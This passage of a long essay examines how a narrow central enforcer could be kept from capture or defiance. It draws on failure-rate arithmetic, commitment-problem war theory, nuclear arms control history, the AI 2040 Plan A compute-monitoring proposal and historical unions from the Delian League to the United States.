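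Calendar years may also be the wrong way to measure how long a law lasts. For a digital mind running 1,000 times faster than a human brain, a 20-year term would feel like 20,000 years. MacAskill notes that a law could instead expire after people and machines had done a certain amount of computing. But then whoever owned the most computers could bring the deadline forward. Interstellar distances would rule out a universal vote on short terms, however the terms were measured. A colony 15 light years away would need 30 years to send in its votes and hear the result.

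### How long the limits would last

Suppose that all these safeguards together reduce the chance that somebody captures the centre to 0.1 per cent a year. The chance that it is still within its limits after *t* years is then 0.999<sup>*t*</sup>, which falls to one half after about 693 years. This is far longer than democratic constitutions have typically lasted. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that those adopted between 1789 and 2005 have a half-life of 16 years, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 4.2 per cent a year.

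| Chance of failure each year | Years until the odds are even | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 16 | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 693 | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 37% |
| 0.001% | 69,314 | 90% |

A 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk of about one in 100 million. The comparison with constitutions is rough, because many end when people peacefully write a better one, which isn't capture.

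A constant rate may also be misleading, partly because nobody knows in advance how good a design is. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the centre's design is sound and nobody can ever capture it, and a 1 per cent chance that it has a weakness that gives somebody a 10 per cent chance of capturing it each year. The risk in the first year is 0.1 per cent, as before, but the chance that the centre never fails is 99 per cent instead of practically zero. Each safe year is some evidence that the design is sound, so the estimated risk should fall over time.

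The risk could also rise. A ratchet would make control of the centre more valuable every century, and people who had never seen it abuse its power might stop checking it. New technology could break a safeguard that had worked for a thousand years.

The calculation also treats capture as final. In the past it usually wasn't, because dictators died and their successors quarrelled. Suppose the centre has a 0.1 per cent chance of being captured each year and, once captured, a 1 per cent chance each year of returning to its limits. In the long run, it would spend about 9 per cent of the time captured. If AI lets the first person who captures it keep it permanently, that figure rises to 100 per cent. Keeping recovery possible could therefore be as valuable as reducing the chance of capture.

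Much of the danger may also come at particular moments, such as the founding, a major crisis or a change of the enforcer's software. Expiry dates add more of these moments, because each renewal opens the centre's rules to change. Suppose somebody has a 1 per cent chance of seizing the centre at each renewal. With a renewal every 20 years, the centre would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving all 50 renewals in 1,000 years. With a renewal every century, it would have about a 90 per cent chance, but people would have to wait up to 100 years for a renewal at which to correct a mistake in the code.

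## How communities can arm against the centre

A centre that never abuses its power can still fail, even without losing a war, because the communities under it may become too strong to police. Suppose the free-trade port builds good defences and then refuses to let inspectors into one of its laboratories. If forcing a way in would kill thousands of people, the centre may decide that the laboratory is probably harmless and leave it uninspected. Other communities will notice, and some will build defences of their own, until the centre enforces the code only against communities too weak to resist.

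The port might build up troops, computing power or AI systems that rival the centre's. It may do this only for defence, because it fears its neighbours or fears that a tyrant will capture the centre.

### How peaceful neighbours end up armed

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Robert Jervis, 1978) explains how states that want only safety can frighten one another into an arms race. For example, the port buys missiles because it fears the religious order. The order can't be sure what the missiles are for, so it buys some too. The port then concludes that it was right to worry, and both communities end up poorer and no safer.

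Jervis thought the danger depended on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. A state can protect itself without alarming anybody if defence is easier and everyone can tell the two kinds of weapon apart. But if attack is easier and every weapon suits both purposes, even peaceful states have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

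A reliable centre should end this dilemma among the communities, because they don't need armies if it protects them. But it creates another between itself and each community. The port can't tell whether the centre's new fleet is meant for raiding plague laboratories or for occupying ports. The centre can't treat any fortress as purely defensive, because a wall that stops its army also stops its inspectors. Defence dominance, which makes independent states safer from one another, therefore makes a central enforcer's job harder.

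### When the centre would rather fight now

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the *commitment problem* as one reason they sometimes fail to reach it: a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later.

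Suppose control of the port's laboratories is worth 100 units to either side. The centre has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only 60 per cent in five years, once the port has finished its defences. A war would inflict losses of 10 units on the centre and 5 on the port.

If the centre fights now, it gets 90 − 10 = 80 units on average. If it waits, the port could expect 40 − 5 = 35 units from a later war, so the port would refuse any deal that gave it less. The centre could then get 65 at most, so it does better by fighting now.

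More generally, let *V* be the value of what they are disputing, *p* the centre's chance of winning now and *q* its chance later. If a war costs the centre *c* and the community *k*, the centre prefers to strike early when

(*p* − *q*)*V* > *c* + *k*.

The centre strikes when its expected loss from declining power is greater than the total loss from fighting. In the example, these losses are 30 and 15, so it strikes. This simple version leaves out whatever the centre gains while it waits, and assumes the centre would get the best deal available later. A centre that expected a worse deal would have more reason to strike.

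The war is still a waste, because it leaves the centre with 80 units and the port with 5 on average, and both would prefer a permanent split of 87 to 13. The port might offer this split sincerely, but in five years it will be able to demand at least 35, and nobody will be able to hold it to its promise. The centre can enforce contracts between communities, but not contracts to which it is a party.

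Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that shifts in power create a reason to attack when they are both large and fast. If the centre's chance of winning falls by one point a year, it loses only about 1 unit a year, and the port can make up for that by paying more dues or admitting more inspectors. The centre then has no reason to attack in any year. After 30 years without fighting, it is as weak as a sudden 30-point fall would have made it.

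Higher stakes make an early strike more tempting. If the dispute concerns a weapon that could kill everyone and is worth 10,000 units, a one-percentage-point fall in the centre's chance of winning lowers its expected gain by 100 units, far more than it would lose by fighting the war. A centre that exists to prevent catastrophe therefore has an unusually strong reason to attack early, and it may do so because of a mistaken belief about the threat. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of suspected weapons programmes, and their inspectors found no stockpiles afterwards.

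The two sides can avoid this kind of war by agreeing to limit the shift in power, for instance by capping the port's defences. This works only if each can see the other complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites Fearon for the related point that nations are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably check.

### Weapons, wealth and alliances

A community can arm openly, which at least gives the centre a clear warning and something to limit, such as the number of missiles.

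A community can also gain military power by getting rich. OpenAI notes in a paper on international security that general-purpose technology and long-run economic growth have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, for example, was a commercial aid to navigation, but it helped European navies reach nations that had previously been safe from them. Similarly, a factory's owners can build it to make delivery drones without breaking any rule, and it could be making military drones a year later.

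Finally, communities that are each too weak to threaten the centre can act together. A limit on each community's forces doesn't limit the communities' combined strength.

| What communities do | If attacking is easier | If defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Arm openly | A small force may be able to cripple the centre by striking first | A modest fortress can keep inspectors out |
| Grow rich, then convert factories | The speed of conversion matters most | Converting a few factories may be enough |
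| Form a coalition | Both sides have a reason to move first | Members can each hold their own territory without helping one another |

Suppose again that the world has 1,000 equal communities and a centre as strong as 300 of them. If attackers need three times the defenders' strength, an old military rule of thumb, a single community must become 100 times stronger before it can hold out alone. If attackers need 30 times, it only has to become ten times stronger.

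Fast economic growth could quickly make a community strong enough to rival the centre. In an Astral Codex Ten scenario, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year with advanced AI while China's grows by 100 per cent. If they start out equal, the American economy will be about nine times larger after ten years. If a community outgrew the centre at the same relative rate, its strength relative to the centre would increase 100-fold in about 21 years. To prevent this, the centre would have to grow as fast as its fastest-growing community, tax that community heavily or limit its growth. Nothing in Nozick's night-watchman state would justify any of these.

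A coalition could get there sooner. Under the three-to-one rule, the centre can attack communities with a combined strength of 100 at any one time. If 200 communities refuse inspections in the same week, it has to leave half of them alone for the moment. If attackers instead needed only a third of the defenders' strength, the centre could defeat 900 communities by attacking first, but 100 communities could also defeat the centre that way. The centre can't safely solve this by banning alliances, because communities forbidden to defend one another can't resist a tyrant.

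Nuclear weapons combine the two cases, because they make it easy to destroy a city but very dangerous to conquer a country that can retaliate. A community with a few missiles that could survive a first strike might deter a centre of almost any size. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that advanced AI will not overturn this mutual vulnerability, though it could spread weapons of mass destruction to many more people. If he is right, no centre could gain a decisive advantage over today's nuclear powers unless they agreed to disarm.

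### The nuclear authority that nobody built

Governments discussed such an agreement in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. A committee led by the senior American diplomat Dean Acheson and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of a public power company, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Nations could still operate safer facilities under licence.

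The consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, didn't trust inspections alone, because inspectors would have to guess whether each nation's enrichment plants were for electricity or for bombs. If only the Authority could run enrichment plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its owner's intentions. The Authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, that would warn the others, which would still have plants on their soil.

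The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and destroying existing ones within three months, and he wanted to keep the veto. At the end of the year, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put it into effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

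Each side asked the other to become weaker first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and territory to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. A better timetable might not have helped, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and may never have intended to give it up.

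The United States knew that its nuclear monopoly would end, and Fearon's model predicts an early strike in that situation. Some prominent people called for threats or a preventive war. But the country had only about ten bombs in 1946, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and few Americans wanted another war. In the model, these drawbacks of fighting outweighed the gain from striking early.

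### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved without an enforcer

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, was less ambitious. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being, but they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and got access to civilian nuclear technology in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their facilities, but it has no troops, and a member can leave the treaty with three months' notice.

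In 1963, President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is hard to know how much the treaty kept the number down, because nuclear weapons are expensive, American allies such as Germany and Japan had American protection, and some countries might never have wanted the bomb.

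South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up. It had made six by the end of the 1980s. The government dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and told the public in 1993. Nobody forced it to disarm. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and South Africa's leaders wanted to end their isolation. Some historians add that the white government did not want to leave the bombs to its successors. This case supports reducing the fears that lead communities to arm, though few governments can expect their main threats to recede in the same way.

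North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United States had considered bombing its main nuclear site in 1994, but a war could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. Conventional weapons thus protected the nuclear programme until North Korea had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Security Council has imposed sanctions since 2006, but North Korea has kept its bombs.

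An authority that can inspect but not compel may therefore be enough for communities that mostly want to comply. It would not be enough for a weapon that could kill everyone, because a single community that defied inspectors, as North Korea did, could then kill everyone.

### Plan A and the computing hostages

*AI 2040: Plan A* deals with computing power in a similar way. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal between the United States and China. Each country would regulate its own companies and check what the other was doing, without a global regulator.

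According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the plan's text, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design advanced chips and few factories make them. They would then locate existing chips and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, where each government's auditors could inspect the other's chips. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the initial cost of the hardware in single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

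The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A supplement quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A* estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of it. Astral Codex Ten reports that a secret project with 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

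These are the planners' own estimates, and export controls have a poor record so far. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China, roughly a third of China's total. But the two governments were at odds over those controls, whereas under Plan A both would help with the count. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

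Monitoring can reveal that somebody has broken the deal, but it can't make them stop. Plan A therefore lets each side destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal began. For instance, Chinese data centres might be built in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Kokotajlo explains that the world's computing power will keep growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, a new race might start with ten or a hundred times as much. Destroying the new data centres would return both sides to roughly where they started. This addresses the shifting-power problem, because a country that broke the deal would lose the machines meant to make it stronger.

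The plan also covers ordinary wealth. Countries would limit their growth to one doubling a year by trading a fixed number of permits for computing power, and they would confine AI-driven industry to zones that everyone could monitor. Around 2040, if people were very confident that the AIs were aligned, they would give the AIs the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while humans kept control of everyday policy. This would create a narrow central enforcer, but it would also bring back the problem of 1946, since neither country would want to be the first to give up control of its missiles.

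### Objections to the plan

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. A submarine with nuclear missiles can survive an attack and retaliate later, so its owner can safely wait. A data centre within easy reach of a rival would not survive one, so a false alarm might lead either side to seize or destroy what it could before the other acted.

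His broader objection is that monitoring gives neither country a reason to keep accepting the deal as their relative power changes. China would want access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. He would start with limited inspections, steps both sides can reverse, and independent bodies to settle disputes. This approach seems more likely to happen, but it might be too slow if superintelligence is only a few years away, as Kokotajlo believes.

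The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project, points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements short of destroying computers. In one scene, the US and Chinese presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to ban a risky line of research. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear alarm, because radar can detect missiles, whereas the warning that somebody is about to build a dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A country that depended less on computing might destroy everyone's data centres to gain an advantage. The two countries also start out unequal. The Carnegie Endowment found that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025.

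Kokotajlo replied that he and his colleagues had debated how much structure to include, and that even a loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present one. He offered to adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. This is a fair defence of a first draft, but governments would probably want to see the procedure before they made their economies vulnerable to each other.

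Algorism adds that somebody has to interpret the evidence. A gap in the chip count might come from a clerical error or a secret project, and officials may prefer the explanation that suits them. In many of the planners' own stories of failure, the monitoring works but people explain the warning away.

*Additional research for Plan A* reports a criticism from the researcher Tom Davidson, who thinks the extra computers would be "dry tinder" because their owners could quickly switch them to building more powerful AI if the rules collapsed. Destroying the computers would prevent this only if somebody did it in time. A variant of the plan would limit the number of computers in the first place, which might be easier to enforce.

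Technical progress also limits how long the deal can last. Astral Codex Ten expects that researchers will eventually be able to train dangerous AI on university-scale hardware, at which point counting data centres will no longer be enough. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants to delay this by restricting what researchers may publish. A reply warns that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

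Rodriguez and Cox report that the planners give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, while Friedman cites individual estimates of 3 to 15 per cent. According to Friedman, the planners also estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. This equals a steady risk of about 6 per cent a year, which is higher than the failure rate of democratic constitutions.

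### How well armed communities should be

Weapons that would help communities resist a tyrannical centre would also help them resist a legitimate one. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, so it might not have been able to use them. Other governments could still reasonably conclude that disarming is a mistake unless they have reliable protection.

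Suppose that, over a century, arming the communities would cut the chance that a captured centre could subdue them from 100 per cent to 20 per cent, but raise the chance that an honest centre failed to prevent a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, the communities should arm if the chance of capture exceeds about 5 per cent. If the catastrophe is ten times worse because it would kill everybody, they should arm only if the chance of capture exceeds about 33 per cent. A centre with a 0.1 per cent chance of capture each year has roughly a 10 per cent chance over the century. People who agreed on all these probabilities could therefore still disagree about whether to arm, because they disagreed about how much worse extinction is than tyranny.

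The kind of weapon matters as well as the amount. A raid on a plague laboratory might take one night, whereas a tyrant has to keep his forces in place for years. Rifles in private homes would do little to stop the raid, but they could inflict heavy losses during a long occupation. American states once kept militias partly for this reason. Heavy air defences would obstruct both the raid and the occupation. A designer could therefore let communities have weapons that wear down an occupying force but forbid those that can keep a force out. This would work less well against robots, because losing them leaves no grieving families to put pressure on the government.

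Communities could also hold their power jointly. The centre's machines might be built to stop working if 400 of the 1,000 communities withdrew their consent, much as Bostrom's cryptographic keys would let several countries halt an AI company together. No single community could use this to shield a laboratory. But 400 communities could switch off the centre for a bad reason, and the centre might find a way to run without their consent.

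## Historical unions with a narrow centre

Communities that supply a centre's soldiers and money can withhold them, but they may give up that power without noticing, as the allies of Athens did in the fifth century BC. Their alliance was one of several unions that had a centre with limited duties and members that mostly governed themselves. Each case shows what the centre could do, who held the weapons, how people fared inside the communities, and how the arrangement ended or changed. Nobody set up these unions to test a theory, and none treated all its people as equals.

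### The Delian League

In 478 BC, after Greek forces had driven back a Persian invasion, Athens and many cities around the Aegean formed an alliance to continue the war. Historians call it the Delian League because it kept its treasury on the island of Delos. Members kept their own laws but each contributed either money or crewed warships, and Athens commanded the fleet.

Most of Athens's allies came to prefer paying Athens to supplying their own ships. Suppose Athens starts with 100 warships and ten allies have 20 each. If one ally disbands its fleet and pays Athens to run 20 more ships, Athens has 120 against the other allies' 180, and they have little to fear. Once eight allies have done this, Athens has 260 and the allies have 40. The Athenian historian Thucydides blamed the allies for their own subjection on roughly these grounds. Their money built up the Athenian navy, so when they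 rebelled they lacked the ships and experience to win.

Naxos tried to leave the Delian League in about 470 BC, and Athens besieged it until it gave in. Thasos rebelled a few years later over trade and a mine, and lost its fleet and its walls. By 431 BC only Chios and Lesbos still supplied ships.

Athens, the League's centre, took on more duties as its rivals disarmed. It moved the League's treasury to Athens in 454 BC, took over serious trials from allied courts and settled its own citizens on allied land. It kept collecting tribute after the fighting with Persia had largely stopped. Athens often supported democrats against local oligarchs, so poorer people in some cities may have welcomed its rule, though historians disagree about how many did. When Mytilene, the main city on Lesbos, rebelled in 428 BC, the Athenian assembly voted to kill all its men. The next day it reversed the decision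 and executed only those it held most responsible, about a thousand people according to the surviving text. The League ended when Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BC.

Athens founded a second league in 377 BC. Its charter, which survives on stone, banned tribute, garrisons and Athenian ownership of land in member states. Hadfield and Weingast recommend clear limits of this kind, but Athens still posted some garrisons and collected "contributions" in place of tribute. Several important allies broke away in the 350s, and this time Athens was too weak to force them back.

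### The Holy Roman Empire

The Holy Roman Empire covered much of central Europe and had several hundred largely self-governing members, from large principalities to single cities and abbeys. Nobles had long claimed a right to settle grievances by private war, or feud. In 1495, Emperor Maximilian I and the Imperial Diet, an assembly of the members, agreed to a Perpetual Peace that abolished this right. They also founded the Imperial Chamber Court to hear such disputes. Of the historical cases, the Perpetual Peace comes closest to a code that only bans war between communities.

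Feuds continued well into the next century, partly because the court had no soldiers. The Diet grouped most members into regional circles, eventually ten, and each circle raised troops to enforce judgments against its own members. If an offender was too strong for its circle, the Empire as a whole could act. Neighbours thus did most of the enforcing, and they often had interests of their own.

In 1606, Protestants in the city of Donauwörth attacked a Catholic procession. The Aulic Council, a second supreme court that answered to the emperor, condemned the city. A Protestant duke led Donauwörth's circle, so the emperor had the Catholic Duke of Bavaria enforce the judgment instead. He occupied the city, kept it to cover his costs and made it Catholic. Alarmed Protestant princes formed an armed alliance in 1608, and Catholic princes formed another in 1609. The Thirty Years War, which broke out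 in 1618, had many causes, but a biased enforcer had helped persuade both sides to arm.

The courts also restrained some rulers. When Duke Karl Leopold of Mecklenburg imposed illegal taxes and fought his own nobles, the Aulic Council authorised Hanover and a neighbouring duchy to send in troops. The Council later suspended him. Hanover then held several of his districts for decades as security for its expenses. Like Bavaria, it took its payment in territory, which gave it a motive to find the duke guilty.

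The Holy Roman Empire failed to restrain Prussia. After Frederick II invaded Saxony in 1756, the Imperial Diet voted to raise an army against him, but he defeated that army and its French allies at Rossbach in 1757.

The best-known protection for ordinary people was the right to leave. Under the Peace of Augsburg (1555), each prince could generally choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory, and subjects who disagreed could sell their property and go. Calvinists got no protection until 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia ended a war that had killed perhaps a fifth of the Empire's people. Under the new settlement, people who had been free to practise their religion in 1624 generally kept that freedom, whatever their prince believed. Catholics and Protestants in the Diet would now deliberate separately on religious questions, so neither side could outvote the other.

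A prince could still expel people whom the 1624 rule didn't cover, but he had to give them at least three years to leave. In 1731, the Archbishop of Salzburg ordered his Protestants out and gave those without property eight days. He claimed that the treaty didn't protect them because they were rebels. About 20,000 people left, and most found a home in Prussia because its king wanted settlers. The right to leave had become a ruler's power to expel, and the emigrants would have fared much worse if no other ruler had wanted them.

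Subjects could sue their rulers, though some cases in the Chamber Court lasted for generations. The court could intervene in criminal cases only when a local court had broken basic rules of procedure. It stopped some witch trials this way, but local courts still executed roughly 20,000 people for witchcraft.

The Empire lasted 311 years after the Perpetual Peace. In 1803, under French pressure, its larger members absorbed most of the small ones the Empire had long protected. Sixteen princes left in July 1806 to join Napoleon's Confederation of the Rhine, and Francis II gave up the imperial crown that August.

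### The Ottoman millets

The Ottoman Empire gave self-government to religious groups rather than to territories. Christian and Jewish communities, later called *millets*, ran their own courts for matters such as marriage and inheritance, so an Orthodox Christian and a Jew on the same street could live under different family laws.

Older histories describe the Ottoman millets as a uniform system that Sultan Mehmed II set up after he captured Constantinople in 1453. The historian Benjamin Braude argued in 1982 that this was largely a foundation myth. Before the nineteenth century, arrangements varied from place to place, and a patriarch in the capital often had little authority over distant congregations. Armenian tradition dates the Armenian patriarchate of Constantinople to 1461, but the office gained its wider powers over centuries. Because the millets followed no single plan for most of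 their 400 years, they are weak evidence that a planned division of authority can work for that long.

The sultan controlled the army, and the communities had no means of resisting him. Christians and Jews paid a special tax, and Islamic courts gave their testimony against Muslims little or no weight. Until the seventeenth century, officials regularly took Christian boys from their families, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers and administrators. Converting to Islam was easy, but until the 1840s people who left it could be executed.

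Christians and Jews could also take many disputes to an Islamic court. Some Christian women did so because its rules on divorce or inheritance suited them better than their church's. This resembles Shachar's proposal to let a woman turn from one authority to another, except that the two authorities were far from equal.

In 1839 and 1856, the Ottoman sultan promised equality to subjects of every religion. In the 1860s, the Greek, Armenian and Jewish communities adopted written regulations that gave laymen a larger role beside the clergy. The arrangement became most systematic shortly before it broke down. Nationalists wanted their own states rather than religious courts, and Russia and other powers justified interfering by claiming to protect Christians. From 1915, the Ottoman government deported and killed the Armenians. Estimates of the number killed range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million.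 The Armenians' courts, schools and patriarch could do very little against the state's army.

### Switzerland's short war

In 1815, 22 Swiss cantons signed a Federal Treaty. Their delegates met in a Diet, where each canton had one vote and delegates followed instructions from home. The Diet conducted foreign policy and could call on troops from the cantons, which were otherwise close to sovereign.

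A quarrel over religion broke this arrangement. Aargau closed its monasteries in 1841, although the treaty guaranteed them, and Lucerne gave Jesuits a role in its schools in 1844. Armed volunteers from other cantons then tried twice to overthrow Lucerne's government. In 1845, seven Catholic cantons formed a defensive alliance, which their opponents called the *Sonderbund*, or "separate alliance". The Diet had failed to protect these cantons, but it treated their alliance as a breach of the treaty, and in July 1847 a majority of cantons voted to dissolve it.

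The war lasted from 3 to 29 November. General Guillaume Henri Dufour led about 99,000 men against 79,000, moved quickly and ordered his soldiers to spare prisoners and the wounded. About 100 people died.

The victors wrote a federal constitution, which fifteen and a half cantons accepted and six and a half rejected (half-cantons have half a vote), and it applied to all of them. It banned separate political alliances. It also gave each canton equal weight in the upper house of parliament, so the losers kept a real share of power. The federal government could not keep a standing army, and no canton could keep more than 300 standing troops without permission. In an emergency, the government had to call up citizens, who went home afterwards.

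The new centre was slow to help people whom a canton's majority excluded. The constitution at first guaranteed freedom of settlement only to Christians and did not extend it to Jews until 1866. Women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden refused to let women vote on cantonal matters until the Federal Supreme Court overruled them in 1990.

Swiss federal power has grown, but voters have kept unusual control over it. The federal government first levied an income tax during the First World War, as a temporary measure. The tax returned and stayed, much as Higgs's ratchet would predict, but the authority to collect it still expires unless renewed, and in 2018 voters extended it to the end of 2035. *Designing Federalism* (Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova 2004) reports that cantons and local governments raised 43 per cent of Swiss public revenue in 1997,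 while their counterparts in Malaysia, also a federation, raised 15 per cent.

### The United States and its divided arms

Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, the American Congress could not levy taxes, and any amendment needed the consent of all 13 states. In 1786, indebted farmers in Massachusetts rebelled under Daniel Shays. Congress failed to raise a force against them, and many local militiamen refused to fight.

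The Constitution of 1787 let Congress tax, raise an army and call out the states' militias, but the states still appointed the militias' officers. Daus-Haberle (2021) counts six uses of "militia" in the Constitution and Bill of Rights, the same number as for "tax". In *The Federalist*, James Madison estimated that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, which would face nearly half a million armed citizens if the government turned tyrannical.

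Deudney (1995), in *The Philadelphian system*, describes the American union of 1787–1861 as a system of mutual restraint, which he calls negarchy. It wasn't a state because it had no monopoly on legitimate violence, and its members had given up too much autonomy to be independent states.

In the early United States, a president usually needed some states to cooperate before he could use force on a large scale. George Washington put down a tax revolt in 1794 with nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states. During the War of 1812, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to hand over their militias for a war they opposed. South Carolina went further in 1832 and declared two federal tariffs void within its borders, a step known as *nullification*. Congress authorised force and lowered the tariffs at the same time, and South Carolina backed down.

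The system also depended on conditions that no constitution could create. An ocean separated it from the strongest armies, and the number of free and slave states had to stay in balance. Deudney notes that admitting two free states in a row, Minnesota and Oregon, made the South's position look impossible to recover unless the country expanded into the Caribbean.

In his later book, *Bounding Power*, Deudney suggests that a world government could work in a similar way, without a monopoly of force. In a review reposted on the blog *The Long View*, Reilly (2020) objects that nobody can govern a region that nobody can conquer. This objection is strong against a centre that has to raid laboratories, but weaker against a union that only needs to stop invasions. Reilly also thinks that Deudney trusts procedures too much, since checks and balances need honest officials. The economists Cruz Marquis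 and Christopher Coyne also reject applying the Philadelphian System internationally, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*.

### Slavery and the Fourteenth Amendment

In 1860, the United States held almost four million people in slavery. Most politicians agreed that the federal government could not abolish slavery inside a state. But the Constitution required people who had escaped to a free state to be returned, and in 1850 Congress passed a much harsher law to enforce this. Federal commissioners decided each case without a jury, and the accused could not testify. A commissioner earned $10 for sending a person into slavery and $5 for setting one free. Officials could order bystanders to help with a capture.

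The centre therefore used its limited powers to deny enslaved people a right to leave. North and South also switched positions on states' rights. Southern leaders wanted Washington to override Northern states that protected fugitives, and Wisconsin's highest court declared the 1850 law unconstitutional. Both North and South favoured a narrow centre when it protected their own institutions and a strong one when they needed its help.

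Eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861, and the war that followed killed roughly 700,000 people. The Thirteenth Amendment (1865) abolished slavery. The Fourteenth (1868) made everyone born in the United States and subject to its laws a citizen, and forbade states to deny anyone due process or the equal protection of the laws. These amendments gave the federal government authority over how a state treated its own people. Kukathas opposes giving the centre this kind of authority, but Green's argument requires it.

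The new rights lasted only as long as somebody enforced them. After federal troops stopped protecting black voters in the 1870s, Southern states gradually took the vote away from most of them. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard, the successor to its militia, to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in paratroopers. According to *The State, War-Making & Democratization in the United States*, federal military power has tended to worsen threats to democracy, and the main exceptions were the periods after the Civil War and during the civil rights movement.

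### How a short list of powers grew

The US Constitution lists the powers of Congress, including the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". In 1941, an Ohio farmer named Roscoe Filburn harvested 23 acres of wheat when federal rules allowed him 11.1, and the government fined him $117.11. Filburn objected that he had meant to use the extra wheat on his own farm. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, reasoning that a farmer who grows his own wheat buys less of it, and that many farmers doing the same would affect the national market.

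With this reasoning, Congress could regulate almost anything that people do in large numbers. The list of powers was still closed, but the Court now read one item on it very broadly. Congress later relied on the same clause to ban racial segregation in hotels and restaurants, so people who want a strictly narrow centre have to give up some of its best laws as well as its wheat quotas. The Court began to limit this power again in 1995.

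As the federal government gained power, it also raised a larger share of public revenue. Filippov and colleagues report that in 1902 it raised about 60 cents for every dollar that state and local governments raised. A century later the amounts were about equal. Control over military force changed even more, because the president can now take command of the National Guard. Donald Trump did this in California in June 2025, against the governor's wishes. *Agonistic Federalism*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a sudden rise in conflict between Washington and the states in the first six months of Trump's second term.

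| Union | What the centre could do | Who held the arms | People inside the communities | How it ended or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delian League, 478–404 BC | Fight Persia and collect contributions | Members at first, then mostly Athens | Athens often backed local democrats but punished revolts brutally | Became an empire; Sparta defeated it |
| Holy Roman Empire, 1495–1806 | Ban feuds, judge disputes and, at times, restrain rulers | Members, including the emperor as a ruler of his own lands | Could sue or emigrate; some rulers expelled them | Princes left under pressure from Napoleon |
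| Ottoman millets, to the early 1920s | Almost anything | The sultan | Religious courts, with unequal status | Reform, nationalism and mass killing |
| Switzerland, 1815–1848 | Conduct foreign policy and call on troops | Cantons | Depended largely on the canton | A short civil war and a federal constitution |
| United States, 1787–1861 | Tax, make war, regulate trade between states | States and a small federal army | Slavery, with federal help in recapturing fugitives | Civil war, then national guarantees of rights |

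### Riker's bargain

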